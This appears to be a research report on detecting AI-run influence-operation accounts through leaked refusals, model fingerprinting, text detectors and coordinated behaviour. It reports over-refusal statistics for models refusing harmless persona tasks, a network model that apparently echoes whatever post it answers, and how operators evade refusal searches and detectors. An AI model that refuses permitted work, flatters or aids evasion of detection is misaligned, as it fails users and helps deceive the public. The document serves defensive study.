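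A stated purpose can also trigger refusals. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether four models would write misleading arguments. When the request began by saying the user was running a political campaign, one model refused every time and another refused 85.2% of the time, while the other two almost never did. The content of the claim made hardly any difference, and the models almost never refused the same task when the request stated another purpose. *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, found a similar spread when it tested whether eight models would help build disinformation bots, with vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%.

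*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models a persona and a harmless task, then measured how often they refused. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, the models refused 14.68% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 0% to 87.36%. When asked to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they refused 1.37% of the time on average. Almost every fake account has a persona, so some of its refusals may be unrelated to the message it is spreading.

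These experiments do not give a single refusal rate for influence operations. A leaked refusal is most likely when a cautious model receives a hostile request, and operators can change both the model and the request.

### From stock phrases to partial answers

Yang and Menczer could find fox8 with one search because ChatGPT declined so many requests in nearly the same words. Developers have since changed how models respond to requests they shouldn't fully carry out.

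*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes this change. Earlier safety training taught a model to judge the request and then either answer or refuse, whereas safe-completion training judges the answer. The model first learns to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to the harm they could do and rewards helpful ones, including those that help only indirectly. A model trained this way does best by giving whatever part of the answer is safe. OpenAI found that GPT-5, which had this training, refused outright less often than its earlier model o3 and more often gave partial answers or redirected users to something safe.

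*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research with the same aim, in which models give explanations and safer alternatives rather than a bare refusal. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the "safe completion rate" as its main measure for difficult prompts. An answer passes if it stays within the rules, whether it is a refusal or a harmless partial answer. OpenAI also reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, so fewer of these responses would reveal that an account is automated.

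Suppose an operator asks for a post accusing a politician of taking bribes. A model from 2023 might have returned an apology beginning with the stock phrase. A newer one might write that voters deserve clear answers about the politician's finances. The second text does less damage, but nobody seeing it on an account would recognise it as a partial refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol fit this pattern in InfoOps Bench, where it toned down 35.4% of claims and included a post in every answer.

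Some partial answers remain recognisable. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wanted a scene for a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 wrote the scene but left out the words of the call, explaining that they would work just as well outside the story. If a bot published this explanation, it would be as revealing as a refusal. But the model wrote it for that one request, so it shares no fixed phrase with other leaks. An investigator would have to find it by chance or search by meaning.

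Corrections may expose accounts in another way. A remark that the claim was false or doubtful appeared in 62.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. If some of these remarks were left in the published text, an account built to spread Russian state propaganda would repeatedly contradict that propaganda. Followers might notice the inconsistency, although people contradict themselves too.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The system card describes this for knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses, not for political posts. Applying it to influence operations could make the model refuse more often for the users investigators are trying to find.

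### Refusals that software can read

AI providers now label some refusals so that their customers' software can recognise them, rather than returning them all as ordinary text. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for refusals, and Anthropic's can return "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Legitimate customers need these labels, for instance so that a shop's chatbot can hand the conversation to an employee when the model declines to answer.

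Sometimes the customer sees no refusal text. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 handled flagged prompts during independent tests. Through the API, the safeguards stopped a flagged prompt before it reached the model, and the tester got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers who read only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

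Quelle and colleagues found a similar block at Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. They asked for posts about well-documented facts that are critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. Moonshot's interface rejected 55 of the 200 requests with an error code before the model could respond. A careless program might still publish an error message, which is what the hisvault.eth hoax pretended had happened. But a search for refusal phrases would miss a bare error code because it doesn't resemble a chatbot's apology.

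These labels make leaks less likely for any customer whose software uses them, including an operator with little skill. But a refusal gets no label if the provider doesn't classify it as one, and a toned-down post looks like an ordinary success.

### How many refusals reach the public

The operator's checks affect how likely an account is to post a refusal. Let r be the share of requests that the model refuses, m the share of those refusals that the checks miss, and n the number of posts from the account. Each post has a probability rm of being a leaked refusal. If the posts are independent, the account leaks no refusals with probability (1 − rm)^n, so it leaks at least one with probability 1 − (1 − rm)^n.

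The following figures use invented rates. They assume that the model refuses 1% of requests and that each account posts 150 times.

| Refusals caught by checks | Chance that one account leaks | Expected leaks from 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 1,500 |
| 90% | 14% | 150 |
| 99% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 99.9% | 0.15% | 1.5 |

If operators caught 99% of refusals before posting, a search for leaks would miss more than 98% of their accounts. Finding no leak would also provide almost no evidence about whether a particular account is a bot, unless its operator was careless. If an investigator gives an account a 10% chance of being a bot and finds no leak in its 150 posts, the chance falls only to 9.9% with these checks, compared with about 2.4% without any.

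The same 1,000 accounts would still publish about 15 leaked refusals, and one may be enough to start an investigation. Under these assumptions, a network of only 200 accounts has a 95% chance of publishing at least one. Investigators can then look for other accounts that share links or targets with the one that leaked, as Yang and Menczer did with the three fox8 websites. Leaks are thus a poor way to classify individual accounts but a better way to start investigating a large network. They are much less useful against a small network, since ten accounts with the same checks would have about a 14% chance of publishing one.

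Some measured rates can replace the invented 1%. At the 0.6% that Yu and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5, an unchecked account would have a 59% chance of leaking in 150 posts, and at Sonnet 5's 2.4% the chance would be 97%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post in all 1,088 of its answers in InfoOps Bench, but a model with a true failure rate of almost 0.3% could also produce that result, and that rate would expose about a third of unchecked accounts over 150 posts.

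The rough estimate for fox8 gives a value of the product rm for a real botnet. The estimate is an average of about 0.11 leaks per account in samples of up to 200 tweets, or at least one leak per 1,800 tweets or so. At that rate, about 8% of accounts would leak in 150 posts. Nobody outside the operation can tell whether the rate is low because the model seldom refused or because the operator caught most of the refusals.

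Real refusals cluster around hostile subjects, so they are not independent. Suppose a tenth of the accounts handle all the attacks and get refusals 10% of the time, while the rest get none. The average refusal rate is still 1%, and 1,000 unchecked accounts still produce 1,500 leaks, but these all come from the same 100 accounts, so 10% of accounts leak instead of 78%.

The wording of refusals affects both how many leak and how many of those investigators find. A fixed phrase is easy for investigators to search for, but just as easy for an operator's software to catch. Individually worded refusals get past simple checks more often but are harder to find afterwards. If s is the share of leaked refusals that a search recognises, investigators can expect to find rms leaks per post. Suppose that varied wording raises m from 1% to 20% but lowers s from 100% to 5%. The 1,000 accounts would then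 publish 300 refusals instead of 15, but investigators would still find only 15. These numbers are chosen so that the two effects cancel out, and real ones could favour either side. Still, a decline in leaks found by phrase searches doesn't prove that operators have become more careful.

### Identifying a model by questioning it

Investigators can question a suspected account instead of waiting for a leak. Muresianu did this informally by asking for a poem about tangerines, and several research groups have tried to make the method systematic.

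Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked in *Bot or Human?* for single questions that separate people from chatbots. Some were easy for people and hard for the models of the time, such as counting characters or recognising a picture made of letters and symbols. Others were easy for models and hard for people, such as recalling obscure facts or doing long calculations. The first kind becomes less useful as models improve. The second kind can expose a bot that answers too well, but a person could answer just as well by looking up the fact or using a calculator, and an account that ignores the question reveals nothing.

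People without such a method tend to ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), which studies how people ask this and whether models disclose that they are AI, collected discussions of the question from Reddit forums about scams, customer service and online therapy. A denial is weak evidence, because we would expect both a real person and a bot with a human persona to deny being an AI.

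Other work tries to identify which model is answering. Pasquini and colleagues designed *LLMmap* (2024) for applications with a built-in language model. The method sends the application a small set of questions chosen because models answer them differently. A second program then takes the questions and answers and compares their pattern with those of known models. Refusals can contribute to this pattern because models differ in what they refuse and how they word it.

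LLMmap did less well when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on the harder problem of identifying the original model behind a modified one. Using eight questions, it ranked the correct original first in five of 22 cases and in its top three in 11. With so few cases, the true rate of ranking the original first could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. This problem is realistic for influence operations because some operators have moved to modified open-weight models such as Dolphin.

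The topics a model refuses may reveal more about its identity than the way it refuses. In InfoOps Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests for posts about uncontroversial facts but only 18% of requests about facts critical of China. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the figures were 100% and 95%. An account that discusses most subjects freely but never mentions Tiananmen Square might therefore be running on a Chinese model. It might equally belong to an operator who supports the Chinese government and told a different model to avoid the subject, or to a person who holds those views.

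*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more robust way to identify models by their refusals. It uses refusal vectors, which describe how a model's internal activity changes when it meets a request that it would decline. These vectors stayed recognisable after further training, compression or merging with another model. Deliberate damage to the model's safety behaviour made the vectors less similar to the original's, but they were still similar enough to distinguish the model from an unrelated one. The drop in similarity can therefore serve as evidence of tampering.

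Measuring these vectors requires access to the model's internal activity, so a researcher who sees only the account can't use the technique. It could help a hosting company checking what its customers run, or police who had seized an operator's server.

Questioning methods need less access, but the account must still reply. LLMmap relies on the application answering every question, and the test with 22 models used up to 650 characters of each answer, more than twice the length of a standard post on X. A fake account may answer once, days later, in a single sentence written in its persona's voice. The accounts in the Clemson network never responded to replies, and suspended accounts can't respond. Investigators' unusual questions could also alert the operator.

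Newer models are also harder to divert from their instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a benchmark that Anthropic cites, single attempts of this kind succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 only 0.1% of the time. These tests covered attempts to make software agents do damage, such as leaking private data, rather than harmless requests for a poem. A bot built to answer strangers may still answer an odd question. But investigators can no longer assume that it will drop its persona, and if an account never replies, they have only its published posts to examine.

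## Experiments on recognising a model by its writing

An account's posts show the writing habits of the model that wrote them, even if the account never replies to an investigator. Many readers know some of these habits, such as frequent use of "delve" and "intricate". In principle, style could expose more accounts than leaked refusals do, because investigators can examine it in every post, not just the very few that contain a refusal.

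### Where the habits come from

A language model first picks up its vocabulary from the text it learns to continue, and later training shifts that vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured this shift in Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. They compared the base version, which only continues text, with a version Meta had trained further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. Both versions received the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the further-trained version used it 51.4 times. The further-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and all but one of these were also more frequent in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

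To see whether human judges could have caused this, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, in which one abstract contained more of the overused words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire judges in poorer countries. In 4,039 valid ratings, they preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. No single judge would notice such a slight preference, but training a model on many judgements could make it overuse the words. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened to Llama, since Meta's further training changed other things too.

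Favourite words also turn up in answers to harmless requests, so they can mark bland posts that would never trigger a refusal.

### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used such words to estimate how much biomedical writing goes through language models. They examined 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. For each word, they compared p, the share of 2024 abstracts containing it, with q, the share expected from its trend in 2021 and 2022.

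The ratio p/q picks out rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The gap p − q picks out common words such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If models caused that increase, they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Ten common words together, including "crucial" and "notably", gave a gap of 13.4 points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. Kobak and colleagues concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

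New subjects also change vocabulary, but mostly through content words. Nearly all the excess words of the Covid years were content words, such as "remdesivir", whereas 379 of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words. A similar count of words in replies to politicians could therefore show that more replies are passing through models, even while scandals and elections change what people discuss.

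This method could not identify the accounts responsible. It can't separate one model's influence from another's, and it also counts people who have started using the words themselves. It works only on a large body of text, because a single post contains too few words. At the rate Juzek and Ward measured in Llama, "nuanced" would appear once in about 19,500 words, or once in about 650 posts of 30 words each.

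### Telling one model from another

A classifier can identify a model by combining many weak signs. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

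Shuffling the words of each answer hardly lowered the accuracy, so much of the difference between models lies in which words they use. Content matters as well, since accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers. Preference training isn't the only source of these differences, because the classifier also separated four base models, which have had no such training, 87.3% of the time. It reached 96.3% for the further-trained versions of the same models, although Sun and colleagues used different prompts for the two groups.

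Related models are harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. When Sun and colleagues told the four further-trained models to answer in at most 100 words, the classifier was still right 93% of the time. It was right about 50% of the time from the first token alone (a word or part of one), partly because chatbots open their answers in characteristic ways, such as "Certainly!", that would rarely appear in a fake citizen's reply to a senator.

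Identifying the model is harder for an investigator than it was in this experiment. Every text came from a model on a short list, and each model answered without a persona. If an operator used a model that was not on the list, the classifier would still attribute the text to one that was. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's output inherits many of its habits, so the classifier could mistake one for the other.

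### The detectors that failed on fox8

General text detectors are built for the simpler task of telling whether a model wrote a text. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since models tend to choose predictable words. Binoculars, for example, compares how predictable a text is to two related models. Others, such as OpenAI's January 2023 detector, are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing.

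Yang and Menczer tried two detectors on the fox8 botnet. One, the commercial product GPTZero, needed at least 250 characters, so they joined each bot's tweets into one text. It gave every combined text a near-zero probability of being machine-written, and did the same for the tweets that identified their author as an AI language model.

OpenAI's detector also scored most of the joined texts near zero, perhaps because tweets written on separate occasions don't read like one document. It did better on individual tweets, usually giving the self-revealing ones very high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets were spread from 0 to 100.

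Yang and Menczer then averaged the tweet scores for each account. The bots had a mean of 57.7 and the humans 48.6, and a threshold of 52.7 produced the F1 score of 0.84 on the balanced fox8-23 set. Flagging every account would have scored 0.67, so 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. The humans' averages varied much more than the bots', with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6. If both groups follow normal curves, the threshold catches about 97% of the bots but also flags about 34% of the humans. Those rates reproduce the F1 score of 0.84, so the laboratory figures already implied a very high false positive rate.

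The method flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, which is about as bad as those figures suggest. If 1% of these accounts, or about 20, were bots and the method caught them all, its precision would have been 20/815, or about 2.4%. At that base rate, even a detector that catches every bot needs a false positive rate of about 1% for half of its flags to be right.

A higher threshold would probably not have helped, since few of even the 250 highest-scoring accounts had looked suspicious. The very short tweets that caused many of the errors also raised the random accounts' average score. Among accounts with at least four usable tweets, the random accounts' scores no longer differed significantly from those of the known humans. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that OpenAI later withdrew the detector because it was unreliable.

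### Why short posts are hard

Many detectors score each token and average the scores over the text. Chance variation mostly cancels out in a long text, but a few unusual words can shift the average of a short one considerably. Short human texts therefore have a wider range of average scores, and more of them cross a fixed threshold.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derived the size of this effect. If a threshold gives a false positive rate α on texts of n₀ tokens, its rate on texts of n tokens is 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens would flag 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10.

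The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. This holds for Binoculars, and a threshold set to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% at 10 tokens. It doesn't hold for log-likelihood, a simpler measure of predictability, because short human texts score lower on it. A log-likelihood threshold set in the same way flagged only 1% of human texts at 10 tokens, but it also caught fewer machine-written ones.

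Setting a separate threshold for each text length solves the false-positive problem, but short texts still provide little evidence. The table gives the recall that Janga and Zhan measured with thresholds meant to flag 5% of human texts at every length.

| Length in tokens | Recall of Binoculars | Recall of log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
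| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

A 30-word post has about 40 tokens, so Binoculars would miss roughly four out of five machine-written posts of that length. At 10 tokens, detection by log-likelihood was no better than guessing. If 1% of 50-token texts were machine-written, only about 4% of the texts Binoculars flagged would be machine-written. Janga and Zhan used encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, which are tidier than most social media posts.

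They also derived how long a text must be for a detector to reach a given recall. The required length grows with the inverse square of the difference between human and machine text, so halving that difference quadruples the length. They estimate that a log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine-written texts at a 5% false positive rate.

### Pooling an account's posts

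Few posts reach 1,100 tokens, but fewer than 30 posts of ordinary length from one account add up to that many. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested how much it helps to pool an account's posts. They trained detectors on model-written imitations of real Reddit and Telegram users, then applied them to fox8-23, which was not in the training data. They measured performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

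One of the best detectors had an AUC of 0.72 on single tweets. Averaging its scores across each account's tweets raised the AUC to 0.989, and 20 tweets per account were enough to reach about 0.97. Weak detectors also improved. One that looks for human grammatical errors went from 0.59 to 0.81.

If the scores of an account's tweets were independent and normally distributed, averaging 20 of them should have raised the AUC from 0.72 to above 0.99. The measured figure is lower, probably because posts by the same author resemble one another. Averaging reduces random variation between posts, but a person whose ordinary style resembles a model's will score high consistently, so more posts from that person increase the detector's confidence in the wrong answer.

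An AUC of 0.97 is still far too low to justify banning accounts. If the scores for bots and genuine accounts follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 63% of bots while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine accounts. If 1% of all accounts were bots, about 39% of the flagged accounts would be bots. That is much better than 2.4% and makes a useful shortlist, but most of the people on it would be innocent.

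Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that fox8's bots were relatively easy to spot. The bots wrote mostly about cryptocurrency, and the human tweets in the dataset are years older, so a detector may rely on differences in topic and period as well as authorship.

Pooling has to average the scores, because if an account is flagged as soon as one post looks machine-written, each extra post raises the chance of a false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and another commercial detector, Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely flagged a single essay wrongly, but they more often wrongly flagged at least one of an applicant's several essays. Social media accounts can have hundreds of posts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of posts and its errors are independent, 63% of human accounts with 100 posts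 would get at least one flag.

### Newer detectors on social media posts

Commercial detectors have improved since fox8. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, took 11,000 human tweets on 11 divisive subjects, such as abortion and Brexit, and had models write tweets with the same topics and opinions. On sets with equal numbers of human and GPT-4o tweets, GPTZero classified 94.5% correctly. Three other detectors, used as supplied, classified only 38% to 57% correctly. A detector that the researchers had trained on GPT-4o's tweets reached 99.9%.

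These figures are high partly because GPT-4o's tweets were so unlike people's. It used far more emojis than people, wrote longer tweets with more hashtags, and seldom mentioned other users or included links. Models adapted to imitate social media writing are much harder for both programs and people to detect.

Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested detectors on posts about nine disasters. The machine-written posts came from an adapted version of Qwen2.5. They chose disasters because a false call for rescue could divert a boat or a medical team. Across 14 combinations of detection method and underlying model, the AUC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, which is no better than guessing. With a threshold chosen to keep false positives low, the best combination caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts.

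Training one detector on other disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.817, but Zhou and Zhan found that much of the gain came from formatting. Seven surface features, such as hashtags, punctuation and length, were enough to distinguish original human posts from factual machine-written ones with an AUC of 0.784. When the researchers evened out these features, the trained detector's AUC on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. Such a detector may therefore work well against one network and fail against another that formats its posts differently.

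### When a new model arrives

Even on longer texts, a detector's accuracy depends on which models its developers knew. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used 23 model versions released by OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba between June 2023 and August 2026 to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written abstracts.

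Detectors typically caught 99.9% of a model version's rewrites when they had been trained on that version. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards, and detectors trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Detection tended to fail where vocabulary had changed most, so a list of words typical of AI writing in 2024 may be of little use for finding bots in 2026.

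Running old and new detectors side by side causes more false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran a separate detector for each of the 23 versions and flagged an abstract if any detector did, they caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram, which NewsGuard uses to find content farms, also wrongly flagged very few human texts (one of 5,000 abstracts, or 0.02%) but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. An investigator can take a flag from such a detector seriously, at least on a text as long as an abstract. The absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a human wrote the text, especially in the months after a major model release.

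### People as detectors

Some people are very good at recognising machine writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge English articles, half of which were written by models. Four readers who seldom or never used models for writing identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also mislabelled about half of the human-written ones, and were confident in their answers. The majority verdict of five readers who often used models for writing was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

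The experts relied most on overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", but also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Many other readers look for punctuation such as the em dash, which operators can easily remove. The majority vote mattered because individual experts could fail badly. One caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, after relying too much on signs of informality.

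Other studies have found much weaker results for social media posts, about which Russell and colleagues make no claim. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people discussion threads with five replies each and asked which replies came from bots. The participants were right 42% of the time. In Dawkins and colleagues' study, people correctly classified 61.2% of tweets when the machine-written ones came from the ordinary GPT-4o.

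Neither study of posts chose participants for their experience with models, so experts might do better, particularly if they could read an account's whole history. Experts would still be too expensive for a first search. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article judged, which is affordable for a shortlist of suspicious accounts but not for everything a platform publishes.

### Genuine users who get flagged

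The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake long human texts for AI writing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a benchmark that includes news, research abstracts and Reddit posts, and neither flagged any. With only 200 texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 150 of 10,000 genuine accounts.

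The mistakes may also fall mainly on particular groups. Non-native speakers often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. At standard settings, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple measure of predictability. Seven of the 13 detectors flagged more than a quarter of the manuscripts.

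Park and colleagues also tested versions of the same manuscripts that professional editors had corrected by hand. The editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The writers and their arguments had not changed, so the detectors must have been responding partly to the polish of the prose. The study included no native speakers, so it can't show how much worse non-native speakers fare.

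This bias is a particular problem in a search for foreign influence operations, because a genuine immigrant or foreign student who writes in English about American politics may resemble the accounts that investigators are looking for. Averaging over many of a person's posts doesn't help, because the trait that misleads the detector is present in all of them.

Other genuine users write their own posts and have a model correct them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human abstracts that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. Both detectors have a "mixed" label for such cases, but in the study of admissions essays, counting "mixed" results as AI use and accepting less certain verdicts made GPTZero's false positive rate on old essays about ten times higher.

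A detector may correctly flag a post as edited by a model and still mislead an investigator about who runs the account. Suppose that genuine social media users have models process their posts 13.5% of the time, as biomedical authors do with abstracts. On a platform with 10,000 accounts, 100 of them run by software, a perfect detector of machine writing would flag about 1,440 accounts, and only 7% of those would be machine-run. The rest would belong to genuine users whose posts a model had processed, so improving the detector would not help.

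### Machine writing, a particular model or an operation

A high average score over dozens of posts can be good evidence that a model wrote or edited them, if the detector was trained on similar models and similar kinds of text. It is weak evidence of which model was used, because a detector trained on one company's model may detect another's text just as well. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector for a late 2024 version of GPT-4o flagged 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3.

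To identify the model, an investigator would need a classifier like the one Sun and colleagues built. It would have to be trained on short posts from every plausible candidate, written in the right kind of persona, and updated with each new model release. The researchers who studied the Clemson network identified Dolphin without a classifier because the model's name appeared in the posts.

Style alone can't establish that accounts belong to the same operation, because unrelated people who write with ChatGPT will share its style, and one operator can use different models for different accounts. A shared change of style would be stronger evidence. If hundreds of accounts switched from one company's model to another's in the same month, as the Clemson network did in June 2024, coincidence would be unlikely. Investigators would still have to rule out an update by the provider, which can change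 the writing of many unrelated users on the same day.

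## What account behaviour and platform takedowns show

Besides its posts, an account publicly shows its creation date, its followers, and whom it replied to and when. A language model can reword a message endlessly, but an operator who wants many accounts to promote one cause still has to direct them at the same people, links or events.

### Scoring one account at a time

Researchers build a supervised detector by describing each labelled account as a set of numbers and training a program to find the combinations that separate bots from humans. Botometer, one such detector, uses numbers that describe an account's profile, posts and social connections. It gives each account an overall score from 0 to 5 and sub-scores for particular types of bot.

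Botometer missed nearly all of the fox8 bots on each of these scores when Yang and Menczer counted anything above 2.5 as a detection. It had been trained on bots that predated ChatGPT, and the fox8 accounts looked little like them. Most were more than seven years old. On average, the fox8 accounts had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted about 150 tweets. Some posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram and other sites.

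Operators can acquire old accounts, which look trustworthy. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the owners were probably storing them until they were old enough to be useful. Neither a text detector nor a search for refusals could have found the dormant accounts, because they had no posts to analyse.

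The fox8 bots did have one peculiarity: their mix of tweet types varied little from bot to bot. On average, 26% of their tweets were original, 36% were replies, and 38% were retweets or quotes. Many people have a similar mix, so it would not make a single account look suspicious, but the human accounts used for comparison varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspected that one program chose every bot's next action at random, using the same probabilities for each.

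### Finding accounts that act alike

Unsupervised detection looks for such resemblances without labelled examples. The investigator chooses a type of behaviour, such as the people an account replies to, the links it shares or the minutes in which it posts, then represents each account as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every possible reply target, link or time slot. Rare entries usually get more weight, because two accounts that link to the same obscure website have more in common than two that link to the same famous newspaper.

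The next step is to measure how similar each pair of accounts is. A common measure is cosine similarity, which divides the overlap between two vectors by the product of their lengths. If one account has replied to *a* people and another to *b*, with *s* people in common, their similarity is *s*/√(*ab*). Two accounts that replied to 50 and 40 people, with 30 in common, score 0.67. With only three in common, they would score 0.07.

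The investigator then sets a threshold, links every pair of accounts that scores above it, and examines the groups that form. The threshold has to be strict because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million passed by chance, there would be about 50 false links. If the set included a botnet of 100 accounts and half of the botnet's 4,950 pairs passed, there would be 2,475 links among those 100 accounts, while most of the false links would join isolated pairs that the investigator could ignore.

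This arithmetic assumes that unrelated people resemble one another only by chance. But fans of the same team or volunteers in the same campaign also share links and targets, and can form a dense cluster too. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that genuine grassroots movements often act in bursts, which makes them hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. An investigator who finds a cluster of accounts that behave alike still has to find out whether their owners are who they claim to be.

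On average, each Fox8 bot followed about 13 of the others and had about 13 followers among them. The uniformity of these counts was more suspicious than their size. Most Twitter users have few followers and a few have enormous numbers, but the bots' follower counts stayed close to the average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If software had assigned links at random, averaging about 13 per bot, the standard deviation would have been about 3.7, so the pattern was closer to random assignment than to the usual distribution of followers on Twitter.

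Random Twitter accounts would hardly ever have replied to one another, so Yang and Menczer compared the fox8 bots with the other 7,972 accounts from their phrase search, whose owners at least seemed to share an interest in AI. One fox8 bot had replied to another in 0.2% of possible pairs, compared with 0.016% in the comparison group. Retweets followed a similar pattern.

The twelvefold difference is partly due to group size. The comparison group was seven times larger, and people in a larger group don't reply to proportionally more of its members. Based on the percentages, the average account replied to about 2.3 other bots in fox8 and about 1.3 other members in the comparison group. The follow links are therefore stronger evidence than the replies that someone had engineered the network.

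Yang and Menczer measured these links after they had identified the bots. They did not test whether a clustering method could have picked fox8 out of all of Twitter, where an investigator doesn't know in advance which behaviour to compare.

### A network that argued with itself

In July 2025, NBC News reported that a network of more than 400 pro-Trump accounts on X had split over the Trump administration's handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. Researchers at Clemson University and Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, had studied the accounts. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) reports that the accounts only replied to other people's posts, usually within five to 15 minutes, and that the network published about 390 posts a day, or roughly one per account.

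Replies about the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, kept calling her "honest" and "transparent" but varied the rest of the sentence. Alethea's detection software can easily match identical posts. It found some of the coordination through account details and posting behaviour, but the varied wording made the wider network harder to detect. Similar text is a sign of coordination, but language models had already made it a weaker one.

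In May and June 2025, about 140 of the accounts started posting about the Epstein files and praised Attorney General Pam Bondi for signalling that she would release them. On 7 July, the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list". Some accounts defended the decision, while others attacked Bondi and Trump. One account that had praised Bondi in May now alleged a cover-up. Another cluster kept praising Leavitt's transparency.

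Alethea attributed the split to the model, which seemed to be reflecting the mood online rather than following a fixed script. A simpler explanation could also be that the model tends to agree with whichever post it is answering, which would put accounts that only write replies on both sides of any argument. Some accounts in the network had also both praised and criticised the television presenter Rachel Maddow.

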